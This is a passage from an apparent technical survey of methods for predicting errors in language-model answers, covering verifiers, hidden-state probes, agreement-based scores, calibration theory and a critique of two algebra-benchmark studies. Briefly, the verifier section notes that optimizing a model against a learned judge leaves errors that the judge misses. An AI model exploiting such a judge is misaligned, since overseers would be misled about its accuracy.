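Someone who knows the task can also predict errors from the question alone. Shakarian, Koyyalamudi and colleagues (2023), in *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)*, used 1,000 algebra problems that came with their equations. In one problem, a whole number is three times another, and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. With $m$ for the smaller number and $n$ for the larger, the equations are

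$$3m - n = 0, \qquad m - n = 6 - 20.$$

A program can count two equations, two unknowns, one multiplication and three subtractions in this problem. Shakarian and colleagues trained two classifiers, both built from decision trees, on such counts and ChatGPT's graded answers. ChatGPT set up the equations for this problem correctly but made a mistake solving them, answering 42 and 14 instead of 21 and 7.

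The counts would be the same if ChatGPT had answered 42 and 14 ten times in a row, so a feature-based predictor can flag a hard problem even when all the answers agree. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Shakarian and colleagues took their counts from the correct equations, which a deployed system would not have. They suggest using equations written by ChatGPT or another solver, since these can have the right number of operations even when they contain errors.

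The classifier needs no access to the model beyond its graded answers, but it is specific to algebra and to how the model was prompted. ChatGPT failed on 84% of the problems when told to give only the final answer and on 20% when it showed its work. A classifier fitted to the answers given without work would greatly overestimate errors when the model shows its work.

### Outcome verifiers

Training a verifier replaces the hand-made features with ones that a model finds in graded answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI established the basic procedure in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using models from the GPT-3 family:

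1. They trained a generator for two passes over the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained a second model on the 750,000 graded solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct.

*V-STaR* (2024) writes this training set as triples $(x, \hat{y}, z)$, where $x$ is the problem, $\hat{y}$ a sampled solution and $z$ its grade, 1 or 0. The verifier learns to predict $z$ from $x$ and $\hat{y}$, while still training on ordinary text prediction on the solutions. Cobbe and colleagues found that this second objective improved the verifier's judgements. They also found that a verifier that output a score after every token did better than one that scored only the finished solution. Their explanation was that scoring every token encourages the verifier to assess the reasoning instead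 of memorizing correct answers.

Because the grades depend only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. This matters little for a system that shows users only the number, but more for a tutor whose students read the steps.

Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier to choose the best of 100 solutions, but one minus its output also works as an error score for a single solution. Because the verifier scores each solution on its content, it can in principle rank one correct solution above nine that share the same wrong answer. It needs only the solution's text, not the generator's probabilities.

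A trained verifier needs many labels. Cobbe and colleagues found that the verifier gave no benefit on small training sets, which they attributed to memorized answers. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, and suggested that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse signs of error in one generator's work. Such signs may not help much on another subject.

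### Step-level and generative verifiers

An outcome label marks ChatGPT's whole solution to the number problem as wrong, even though the first two steps were correct. Step-level verifiers, also called process reward models, score each step separately, and the lowest score can serve as the score for the whole solution.

Finer, step-level labels are harder to obtain. People can mark every step by hand, or a program can have the generator continue the solution several times from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer. If eight of ten continuations succeed after the second step and none after the third, the mistake is probably in the third. But a correct step also gets a low score if the generator usually fails to finish the problem from there. *VeriBound* (2026) studies a third option, training step-level models with formal verification tools.

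Generative verifiers write out an analysis before giving a verdict, so a person can check the reasons. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) credits DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 maths model, with adding "meta-verification", a check on the verifier's analysis, to the training of such verifiers. Without this check, training could reward a verifier for supporting a correct verdict with an error it had invented.

*OmniVerifier-C1* also notes that existing generative verifiers still end with a right-or-wrong decision. An error predictor with an adjustable threshold needs a graded score. The builder can get one from the probability of the verdict token or by averaging several sampled verdicts.

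Verifiers also now take a lot of compute to run. Li and Zhu (2026) observe in *HSRM* that recent step-level verifiers for maths are often large language models themselves, and that each must reread every solution the generator has written. One verifier in their comparison has 7 billion parameters.

Verifiers have a more basic limitation when a system uses them to search for high-scoring answers. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the number of candidate solutions to 400, then began to fall as they added more, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that every learned judge fails under enough optimization for high scores. This is much less of a problem for an error predictor that scores only the answer the user would have received anyway. The problem returns if a developer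 trains the language model to score well on the same verifier, because the remaining errors will tend to be ones the verifier misses.

### Probes on internal states

Kapoor and colleagues tested a probe in which the language model processes the question and its own answer, and a small neural network converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability that the answer is correct. Training changes only the small network. They trained it on about 20,000 graded answers from a range of benchmarks and set aside another 2,000 for temperature scaling. They also tried LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the language model so its internal features can adapt to the task. Good results on free-text answers required this version, which takes more compute.

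Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor that sees only the question. They called its output P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers per question, and if 20 were correct, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Sampling is therefore needed only for training. They trained the entire language model along with the added output, so P(IK) is a probe only in a loose sense.

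Hidden states may help detect errors that can't be detected by comparing repeated answers. Liang and colleagues point out that a model's hidden state determines its token probabilities, which determine how likely each meaning is, and that each stage loses information. Some of the lost information may concern correctness. They trained classifiers on features from each stage, starting with the meanings of 20 sampled answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, adding token probabilities raised AUROC from 0.871 to 0.884, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.908. The gain from hidden states is modest, but it was largest for errors the model made with high confidence.

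Li and Zhu's predictor, HSRM, is somewhere between a probe and a verifier. It takes the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and passes the sequence to a network with about 2 million parameters. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and graded the final answers. If $P$ contains the correct solutions to a problem, $N$ the incorrect ones, and $s_i$ is the score of solution $i$, the training loss is

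$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right).$$

This loss depends only on score differences between solutions to the same problem. Adding 5 to every score on one problem would not change the loss, so nothing in the training makes scores comparable across problems. Such scores can still be used to choose the best of eight solutions to one problem, which is what Li and Zhu designed HSRM to do, but an error predictor has to compare answers to different questions. The loss also skips problems on which all 64 solutions are wrong, including any on which the model always makes the same mistake.

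Some scores based on internal states need no labels. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) compute the Gini impurity of the weights in each attention head, a component that determines how much weight each token gives to the other tokens in the text. A head that puts 90% of its weight on one token and 10% on another scores 0.18, and a head that spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens scores 0.9. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesize that widely spread attention indicates associations that did not stabilize during training. They average the score over all heads, or use graded answers to fit a weight for each head. Both methods add less than 1% to the computation needed to generate the answer.

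When a builder cannot read a closed model's hidden states, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose using those of an open model instead, in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*. The open model reads the question and the closed model's answer, and a classifier learns to predict from the open model's hidden states whether the answer is correct. Training the classifier still requires graded answers from the closed model. The hidden states may show that an answer looks wrong to the open model, but they do not directly record the closed model's own uncertainty.

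### Executable checks

An executable check tests the answer itself, whereas all the predictors so far infer errors from indirect signs. Substituting ChatGPT's 42 and 14 into the number problem shows that 42 is three times 14, but 14 + 20 (34) does not equal 42 + 6 (48). The check would therefore reject the answer even if ChatGPT had given it ten times out of ten.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as symbolic verifiers. It also includes programs that compare an answer with a key, but those need the correct answer, so they grade answers instead of predicting errors. A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If the test is sound, a failure shows that the program has an error. A pass shows only that the program works on the inputs tried, so a sorting function that handles three numbers correctly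 may still crash on an empty list.

A proof checker is stricter, since it checks that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the formal statement is proved, but someone first has to translate the question into formal language, and a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that only formal domains, such as proofs, program execution and games with fixed rules, have verifiers that are accurate, use few resources and are hard to fool. Executable checks need neither access to the model nor graded answers, but they require more task knowledge than any other method here, because someone has to specify what a correct answer must satisfy. Nobody can write such a specification for most diagnoses or summaries. Hybrid verifiers partly address this by running tests first and then using a learned judge to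 assess qualities such as clarity.

### Requirements and model updates

| Method | Access to the model | Labels | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Token probabilities | None | Recheck the threshold |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None, or a few examples in the prompt | Recheck the threshold and calibration |
| Temperature scaling | Token probabilities | A small graded set | Refit one number |
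| Features of the question | None | Graded answers | Grade new answers and refit |
| Text verifier | Text | Many graded solutions, or graded steps | Test on new answers, retrain if necessary |
| Probe | Hidden states | Graded answers | Retrain |
| Executable check | Text | None, but a specification of correct answers | Nothing |

Probes are the most sensitive to model updates. Retraining a language model can change what each number in its hidden states represents, and an old probe cannot run on a new model whose hidden states are a different size. A text verifier still runs, but the new model may make mistakes that the verifier's training examples did not include. Kapoor and colleagues found that a language model can learn to predict errors in another model's answers without seeing that model's internal states, so a verifier may still be useful after the model it checks is replaced.

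## Mathematical limits on what agreement can reveal

A user asks a model ten times when each of two bridges opened. All ten replies are 1912 for the first bridge, which is correct, and 1915 for the second, which is wrong. Entropy, Gini impurity and any other score computed only from each answer's share of the replies must be the same for both bridges, because in each case one answer has a share of 1.

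*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes an abstention filter that failed when the documents supplied with a question contradicted each other and the model followed the same one every time. The model's replies then agreed as fully as they would have if the documents had been consistent. The proposed fix is to check the documents for contradictions, which gives the filter information that the replies do not contain.

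Answers can also disagree when all of them are correct. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites a question about the most common rock in the Earth's crust. Mafic rocks dominate the oceanic crust and granite the continental crust, so a model that gives each answer five times in ten is right every time. Its entropy is 0.69, the same as for a model that answers 1912 five times and 1915 five times when only one year can be correct.

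Researchers call spread in a model's answers aleatoric uncertainty when it comes from the question and epistemic uncertainty when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that consistency scores are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Real questions often violate that condition. The paper introducing AmbigQA, a set of questions with several accepted answers, found ambiguity in more than half of natural queries, and about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous too. Even without ambiguity, a correlation only describes a tendency across many questions, so the model may still give the same wrong answer every time to some of them.

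### A ceiling on AUROC

Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers for which all the samples agreed, and $b$ the share of right answers for which they did. Disagreement scores give unanimous questions the lowest possible error score. AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one and counts ties as half, so each kind of pair can contribute at most the following:

| Wrong answer | Right answer | Share of pairs | Highest possible credit |
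|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unanimous | $ab$ | ½ |
| Unanimous | Split | $a(1-b)$ | 0 |
| Split | Unanimous | $(1-a)b$ | 1 |
| Split | Split | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | 1 |

Multiplying shares by credits and adding them up gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{ab}{2} + (1-a)b + (1-a)(1-b) = 1 - a + \frac{ab}{2}.$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Its samples are unanimous on 80 of the wrong answers and on 720 of the 800 right ones. Then $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.9$, and AUROC cannot exceed 0.78. A newer model gets only 100 wrong, all of which the older model also got wrong. These include the same 80 unanimous errors, and the newer model's samples are unanimous on 855 of its 900 right answers. Now $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.95$, and the ceiling falls to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

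The newer model is no more dangerous despite its lower ceiling. If a system accepted every unanimous answer and rejected the rest, 10% of the answers it accepted would be wrong with the older model (80 of 800) and 8.6% with the newer one (80 of 935). But it would catch only 20% of the newer model's errors, compared with 60% of the older model's. To catch more, it would have to reject unanimous answers, most of which are right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that real models are moving in this direction. It found that as models grew, fully repeated errors stayed about as frequent, while other errors became much rarer.

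The ceiling assumes that the score ranks the split answers perfectly, but this assumption makes little difference in this example. Pairs in which both answers are split make up 6% of all pairs for the older model and 1% for the newer one. Ranking those pairs at random would lower AUROC only to 0.75 and 0.575, so replacing entropy with Gini impurity can change it very little. Scores based on continuous similarity can break ties between unanimous questions when the wording varies, but this helps only if the wording varies more when the answer is wrong.

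In principle, a score could rate some split answers as more likely to be right than unanimous ones, which would raise the ceiling to $1 - ab/2$ (0.82 and 0.62 here). But building such a score would require graded answers to learn which kinds of split tend to occur with right answers. Neither ceiling applies to sequence probability, P(True) or verifiers, because they can give different scores to two unanimous answers.

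### Unanimity by chance

A model whose samples all agree may still give a different answer the next time. If the main answer has a probability of $p$, the chance that all $m$ samples give it is $p^m$:

| Probability of the main answer | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |

If a model gives its most common answer to a question with probability $p = 0.8$, five samples will all agree about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one other answer, we need 14 samples when $p$ is 0.8, 29 when it is 0.9 and 299 when it is 0.99, or roughly $3/(1-p)$.

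More samples help with errors that are unanimous by chance. Suppose that, each time the model is sampled on a question, it has a probability of 0.8 of giving the same answer if that answer is wrong, and 0.98 if it is right. With five samples, $a$ is 0.33, $b$ is 0.90 and the AUROC ceiling is 0.82. With ten, $a$ is 0.11, $b$ is 0.82 and the ceiling is 0.94. But if every wrong answer had a probability of 1, $a$ would be 1 at any sample size and the ceiling would be $b/2$, which is at most 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

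The line between these two kinds of error depends on how researchers sample. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step, all have the same meaning. An answer with a probability of 0.95 appears in all 15 samples 46% of the time, so the label includes some errors that more sampling would expose. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which increases agreement. Two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 at 0.5.

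### Semantic calibration

The ceiling doesn't explain why agreement should track correctness. *Position*, an ICML paper that describes current uncertainty methods as unsupervised clustering, argues that they measure only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. This is true of the formulas, but the answers come from a model trained on human text. If that text is mostly accurate on a subject, training may link how often the model gives an answer to how likely that answer is to be right.

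In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of when this happens. They group a model's possible answers by meaning and call the probability of the largest group the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is correct, for example 70% of the time on questions where the confidence is 0.7.

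Their argument starts from the loss that pretraining minimizes, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual text. Suppose semantic confidence is 0.7 on many questions, but the largest group is correct on only 60% of them. Scaling down every wording in the largest group until they total 0.6, and scaling up all other answers to total 0.4, would change the average loss per question by

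$$-0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} - 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx -0.023 \text{ nats}.$$

Some simple adjustment can therefore always reduce a miscalibrated model's loss. Such an adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $c$ is the semantic confidence and $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment lowers its average loss. The theorem holds for any model, any rule for grouping answers and any distribution of questions, but it doesn't establish whether real models meet either condition.

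Applying the theorem to real models requires assuming that pretraining has already found every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports this assumption only in part. The adjustment must also be shown to be easy to learn, which isn't obvious because a model generates one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, the model has to change the probability of the first word of its response, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up at Paris. There is a proof that a small circuit can make the adjustment if it has such estimates at every token, but a function that a small circuit can compute may still be hard to learn.

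They therefore expected calibration from models that were trained only with the pretraining loss and can predict the distribution of their own answers before starting to write. Many widely used models do not meet both conditions. Developers usually train chat models further with reinforcement learning or preference data, which replaces the loss that the theorem relies on. A model that reasons step by step often cannot predict its answer until it has done the work.

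Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, using two maths datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). On the maths datasets only, they tried chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

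| Model and style of answer | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, short phrase or full sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated, even below 1 billion parameters |
| Instruction-tuned model, short phrase or full sentence | No guarantee | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Base model, chain of thought | No guarantee | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, chain of thought | No guarantee | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

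A comparison of three models based on Mistral-7B suggests that the type of further training affects calibration. One version was trained to imitate example answers, using the same loss as pretraining. It was better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from a single family of small models.

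The underconfidence with chain of thought is less of a problem for an error predictor than overconfidence. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin. Moving the threshold can correct for that, but it can't correct for overconfidence that turns split answers into unanimous ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the self-prediction condition by training small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to output the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of model size and answer style on GSM8K, calibration was worse where the adapters did poorly. This check requires no correct answers, so a builder with access to the weights could run it on a new, unlabeled task.

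However, the check does not show whether the new task resembles the pretraining text, which the theory also requires. A model may predict with certainty that it will repeat a popular misconception. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions, but say that miscalibration on it would be consistent with their theory.

Even perfect semantic calibration does not ensure that agreement separates errors from right answers well. Suppose a calibrated model has a semantic confidence of 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.6 on the other half. The less confident half then contains 80% of the errors, but also 40% of the right answers. A predictor that uses the exact confidence on every question would still have an AUROC of only 0.70.

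### Detection with and without labelled errors

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect errors from true statements alone. Their setting has a countable list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector can look up whether a statement is true in any given world, but does not know which world is real. It receives the statements that are true in the real world one at a time, in any order, and each one eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model produces any false statements, and it succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

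They prove that a detector can succeed in every world on the list if and only if an algorithm could work out from the same true statements which world is real. Identifying the real world in this way is an old problem in learning theory, and it is solvable for very few lists. In one simple unsolvable case, the true statements are either all the whole numbers from 1 upwards or only those from 1 to some unknown $n$, and the language model can produce any number. An adversary repeats the numbers 1 to 50 until the detector concludes that 51 and above are errors. The adversary then reveals 51, 52 and so on until the detector concludes that there are no errors, then goes back to repeating the numbers already shown. Every number eventually appears, so the language model makes no errors, but the detector never settles on that answer.

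Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Detection is possible there, contrary to their claim, because the smallest number in each set identifies that set and must eventually appear. The theorem does not depend on the example.

They prove that detection is always possible if the detector instead receives every statement labelled true or false. The detector only has to wait for a statement labelled false that the language model would produce. If there is one, it will eventually appear.

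Although Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled errors are essential for detection, their theorems have little bearing on scoring individual answers. Their detector judges the language model as a whole, and since every current model makes some errors, a detector that always reported errors would be right. Their proof that detection is possible with labelled errors also involves no generalization, because the detector waits until someone labels the very statement that the model gets wrong, with no limit on how long this takes. The impossibility theorem does not apply to repeated sampling, because their setting represents the language model as a set of statements without recording how often it produces each one.

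They make detection easier than it is in practice by assuming that the training data contains no mistakes, every statement is clearly true or false, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. They argue that an impossibility result under such favourable conditions should carry over to real systems. But they also require the detector to succeed in every possible world, whereas a practical error predictor only has to do better than chance on typical questions. For future work, they suggest the easier task of detecting whether the density of errors exceeds a threshold. The favourable assumptions weaken the positive result, since real labels contain mistakes and cover only a tiny fraction of what a model might write.

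### Extra information and changes of distribution

Labels help error predictors in a more practical way, by allowing them to combine agreement with other information. Let $Y$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, let $S$ be the agreement score and let $Z$ be any extra feature. The ideal predictor outputs the true probability of an error given its inputs, which is $P(Y{=}1 \mid S)$ without the feature and $P(Y{=}1 \mid S, Z)$ with it. Adding the feature reduces the Brier score by

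$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(P(Y{=}1 \mid S, Z) - P(Y{=}1 \mid S)\bigr)^2\Bigr] \ge 0.$$

This is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the feature adds nothing to agreement. The best achievable AUROC cannot fall either, because a predictor with both inputs can use agreement alone. Mbacke and colleagues use the same argument to claim that informative features cannot worsen calibration and may improve it. But an ideal predictor is perfectly calibrated with or without the feature. The feature instead improves the predictor's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

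Of the older model's 800 unanimous answers, 80 are wrong. If 200 of the 800 contain a date, and these include 60 of the errors, the error rate is 30% for answers with dates and 3.3% for the rest. A predictor that uses this difference can give the two groups different scores, which raises the AUROC ceiling from 0.78 to 0.88 and lowers the Brier score on the unanimous answers from 0.090 to 0.077.

Suppose the system is then used on a new subject, where 600 of the 800 unanimous answers contain dates but only 20 of the 80 errors do. The predictor still assigns an error probability of 30% to answers with dates and 3.3% to the others, but the actual rates are reversed. The ceiling drops to 0.68 and the Brier score rises to 0.148, so ignoring dates would give better predictions. This reversal is an extreme case. If dates stopped being informative, the ceiling would return to 0.78, but the predicted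 probabilities would still be wrong.

The guarantee still holds if the mix of questions changes, as long as each combination of inputs has the same error rate as before. For example, if the new subject only involved more dates, the ideal predictor would remain ideal. A real predictor might still fail if few of its graded answers came from similar questions.

Limited data can also keep extra features from improving predictions on a familiar task. Mbacke and colleagues gave their classifiers embeddings of the question in addition to agreement scores and the model's record on similar questions, but found no consistent improvement. They suspect that embeddings contain too many numbers for simple classifiers trained on so little data.

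Agreement can also become less informative when the subject changes. An agreement score of 0.9 may mean 90% accuracy on trivia but much less on popular misconceptions. The score can still rank answers usefully as long as disagreement remains more common among errors than among correct answers, whereas a trained predictor also needs the weights it learned for its other features to stay roughly right. Tan and colleagues, for example, found that probes usually did worse on datasets they weren't trained on.

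## Studies that correlate disagreement with error

Theory does not establish how much task knowledge helps predict errors in practice. Two 2023 studies by a group at Arizona State University allow a rough comparison, because both predicted errors on DRAW-1K, a set of 1,000 algebra word problems. The first, by Shakarian and colleagues in February, used counts of the operations in each problem's true equations, and the second, by Ngu and colleagues in August, used disagreement among repeated answers.

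### Predicting failure from operation counts

Shakarian and colleagues gave ChatGPT all 1,000 problems three times. In January and mid-February, they told it to return only the final numbers. In a third run, also in February, they dropped that instruction and ChatGPT showed its work. On 30 January, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT was better at maths, but the failure rate stayed at 84% when ChatGPT returned only the final numbers.

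In all three runs, ChatGPT failed more often on problems with more additions and subtractions. A straight line fitted to the failure rates had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.821 in January, 0.870 in February when ChatGPT did not show its work, and 0.915 in February when it did. When ChatGPT showed its work, the number of multiplications and divisions was similarly strongly related to failure ($R^2$ of 0.802). More unknowns raised the failure rate only when ChatGPT did not show its work.

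These failure rates count partly right answers as successes. When ChatGPT showed its work, its failure rate was 20%, but 49% of its answers were not fully right (513 were fully right and 287 partly right). For the classifiers, partly right answers seem to have counted as incorrect, since the classifiers' precision and recall imply that about 48% of the answers were labeled incorrect.

The table gives five-fold cross-validation results for the two types of classifier, a random forest and XGBoost. Each classifier trained on four fifths of the problems and predicted the remaining fifth, with each fifth taking a turn as the one predicted.

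| Run | Not fully right | Classifier | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, no work | 87% | Random forest | 88% | 59% | 0.90 |
| January, no work | 87% | XGBoost | 22% | 7% | 0.95 |
| February, no work | 87% | Random forest | 89% | 37% | 0.94 |
| February, no work | 87% | XGBoost | 35% | 5% | 0.98 |
| February, with work | 49% | Random forest | 69% | 18% | 0.78 |
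| February, with work | 49% | XGBoost | 59% | 17% | 0.77 |

Flagging every answer in January would have given a precision of 0.87, so the 0.90 achieved is only a small improvement. The results from when the model showed its work are more informative, but Shakarian and colleagues still thought their classifiers were probably not good enough for practical use.

### Predicting failure from disagreement

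Ngu and colleagues tested their three diversity scores (entropy, Gini impurity and distance from the centroid) on GPT-3.5 with three datasets: DRAW-1K, "CSQA" (9,741 multiple-choice questions) and 3,000 last-letter problems. In a last-letter problem, the model joins the last letters of several words, so "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae". Ngu's project poster, *Diversity Measures for Error Prediction in Large Language Models*, lists 20 replies per question.

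It is unclear which questions "CSQA" contains. The paper describes the dataset as multiple choice but cites *Complex Sequential Question Answering* (Saha, Pahuja and colleagues, 2018), which presents about 200,000 dialogues built from facts in Wikidata. The answers to its questions, such as which rivers flow through both India and China, are lists, counts, or yes or no.

The description does fit a different dataset with the same abbreviation, introduced in *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018). Each of its questions has five options, and TensorFlow's catalogue entry, *commonsense_qa*, lists exactly 9,741 questions in the training split. The citation is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

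Replies to a CommonsenseQA question are single letters that a program can count without error, and a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Some of the disagreement among replies may come from the questions themselves. Two people checked each question, and Talmor and colleagues kept it if at least one chose the intended answer, so the dataset can include questions on which the checkers disagreed.

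Ngu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each dataset. They balanced the training data by repeating examples of the rarer outcome, but did not rebalance the test data. The poster instead describes removing examples of the more common outcome, so it may report a different run. The table shows the results for a ten-layer neural network at a temperature of 0.7. The share of wrong answers is an estimate based on the published precision, recall and accuracy.

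| Dataset | Wrong answers (estimate) | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 39% | 46% | 20% | 0.59 |
| DRAW-1K | 18% | 69% | 22% | 0.41 |
| Last letters | 44% | 74% | 39% | 0.61 |

On DRAW-1K, the network distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 76% accuracy, below the 82% it would have reached by never flagging an answer as wrong. This happened because balanced training makes a classifier more likely to flag answers. That can be sensible when missing an error does more harm than a false alarm, but it makes accuracy a poor measure of the predictor.

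The best AUPRC was 0.703, probably on the last-letter problems, where precision stayed above 0.8 as long as recall was under 0.2. A random score would have an AUPRC of about 0.44 on those problems, so 0.703 is a moderate improvement. On DRAW-1K, precision was above 0.7 in the same recall range, which is further above its base rate of 18%.

Removing either entropy or Gini impurity from the inputs made little difference, as expected, since the two scores usually rank questions the same way. Removing both made the predictions considerably worse, especially on DRAW-1K. The classifiers therefore relied mostly on answer counts rather than distances between embeddings.

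### Comparing the two on DRAW-1K

With work shown, the random forest and the ten-layer network each caught 69% of the errors, with similar false alarm rates. Operation counts had much higher precision than disagreement (0.78 against 0.41), mostly because the shares of wrong answers differed. The last two rows of the table show precision recalculated as if that share were the same for both predictors.

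| | Operation counts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 69% | 69% |
| Right answers flagged | 18% | 22% |
| Reported precision | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Precision if 49% of answers were wrong | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Precision if 18% of answers were wrong | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Even if the network had been tested on all of DRAW-1K, the four-point difference in false alarms would be less than two standard errors. On these figures, a predictor that used no knowledge of algebra did about as well as one given the correct equations.

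This comparison is suggestive at best because the studies differ in several ways. ChatGPT through a web interface and GPT-3.5 through an API may not have been the same model. The share of wrong answers may have dropped from 49% to 18% because Ngu and colleagues took a majority vote, graded partly right answers more leniently, or for some other reason. If the labels changed, the two predictors were tested on different errors.

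Measuring disagreement required 20 replies to each question, whereas counting operations requires none. But the operation counts relied on the true equations, which is an unrealistic advantage.

Neither classifier used both kinds of information. Each can detect errors that the other misses, so a classifier that used both might well have outperformed them.

Both predictors also learned from graded answers to the same kind of question they were tested on, so the classifiers depend on the domain even though they use domain-independent diversity scores. Ngu and colleagues show that these scores are useful inputs on three tasks, but not that a classifier trained on one task works on another.

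### High R-squared values

The raw scores need no training, and Ngu and colleagues report that they correlate closely with failure, with $R^2$ above 0.8 in most cases. For each entropy value, they calculated the failure rate among all questions with at least that much entropy, and separately among all questions with at most that much. They then fitted a line to each set of rates. These are the values at a temperature of 0.7:

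| Dataset | At least this much entropy | At most this much entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.808 | 0.799 |
| DRAW-1K | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| Last letters | 0.876 | 0.979 |

Neighbouring points on such a plot share most of their questions, because every point had to cover at least 100 questions and each point adds only a few to those in the previous one. This smooths out irregularities and can inflate $R^2$. Suppose 1,000 questions fall into five equal groups, from lowest to highest entropy, with failure rates of 10%, 25%, 15%, 30% and 20%. A line through these rates has an $R^2$ of 0.25. If each point combines a group with all the lower-entropy groups, the rates become 10%, 17.5%, 16.7%, 20% and 20%, and the $R^2$ for the same questions rises to 0.75.

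Accumulating the groups from the top down gives an $R^2$ of only 0.04 in this example. Ngu and colleagues found high values in both directions, so their trend is unlikely to be just an artefact of the method. But their exact values can't be compared with an ordinary $R^2$.

A perfect linear fit to the failure rates of groups would not show that a score can pick out individual errors. If the five failure rates were 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, $R^2$ would be 1, but the AUROC would be only 0.625, because 70% of the answers in the group with the highest failure rate would be right. The $R^2$ values for operation counts have the same weakness because they also describe groups. In both studies, the classifier tables are better evidence.

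### When most answers are wrong

Ngu and colleagues found that greater disagreement, measured by distance from the centroid, was associated with more failures when the failure rate was below one half. Above that, the relation sometimes weakened or reversed. At all five temperatures on CSQA, the failure rate rose with distance to a peak and then fell. On the last-letter problems, the trend reversed at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.5.

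They suggest that a model with widely varying answers sometimes hits the right one by chance. This makes sense for CommonsenseQA, where one wrong option was written to seem plausible. A model that consistently picks that option is always wrong, while a model that guesses is right on one question in five. They add that the effect is weaker on DRAW-1K because it is not multiple choice, so guessing is less likely to succeed.

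But the last-letter problems are not multiple choice either, and a guessed string of letters is rarely right. The embeddings may be the cause there, since the distance Sentence-BERT assigns between "ae" and "ee" may have little to do with how different the answers are.

Anyone who uses disagreement to predict a model's errors on a new subject needs to know whether the model gets most answers right there. Finding out requires grading some of the answers, which is a problem for those who want to use disagreement without labels.

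### Choosing the prompt with the least disagreement

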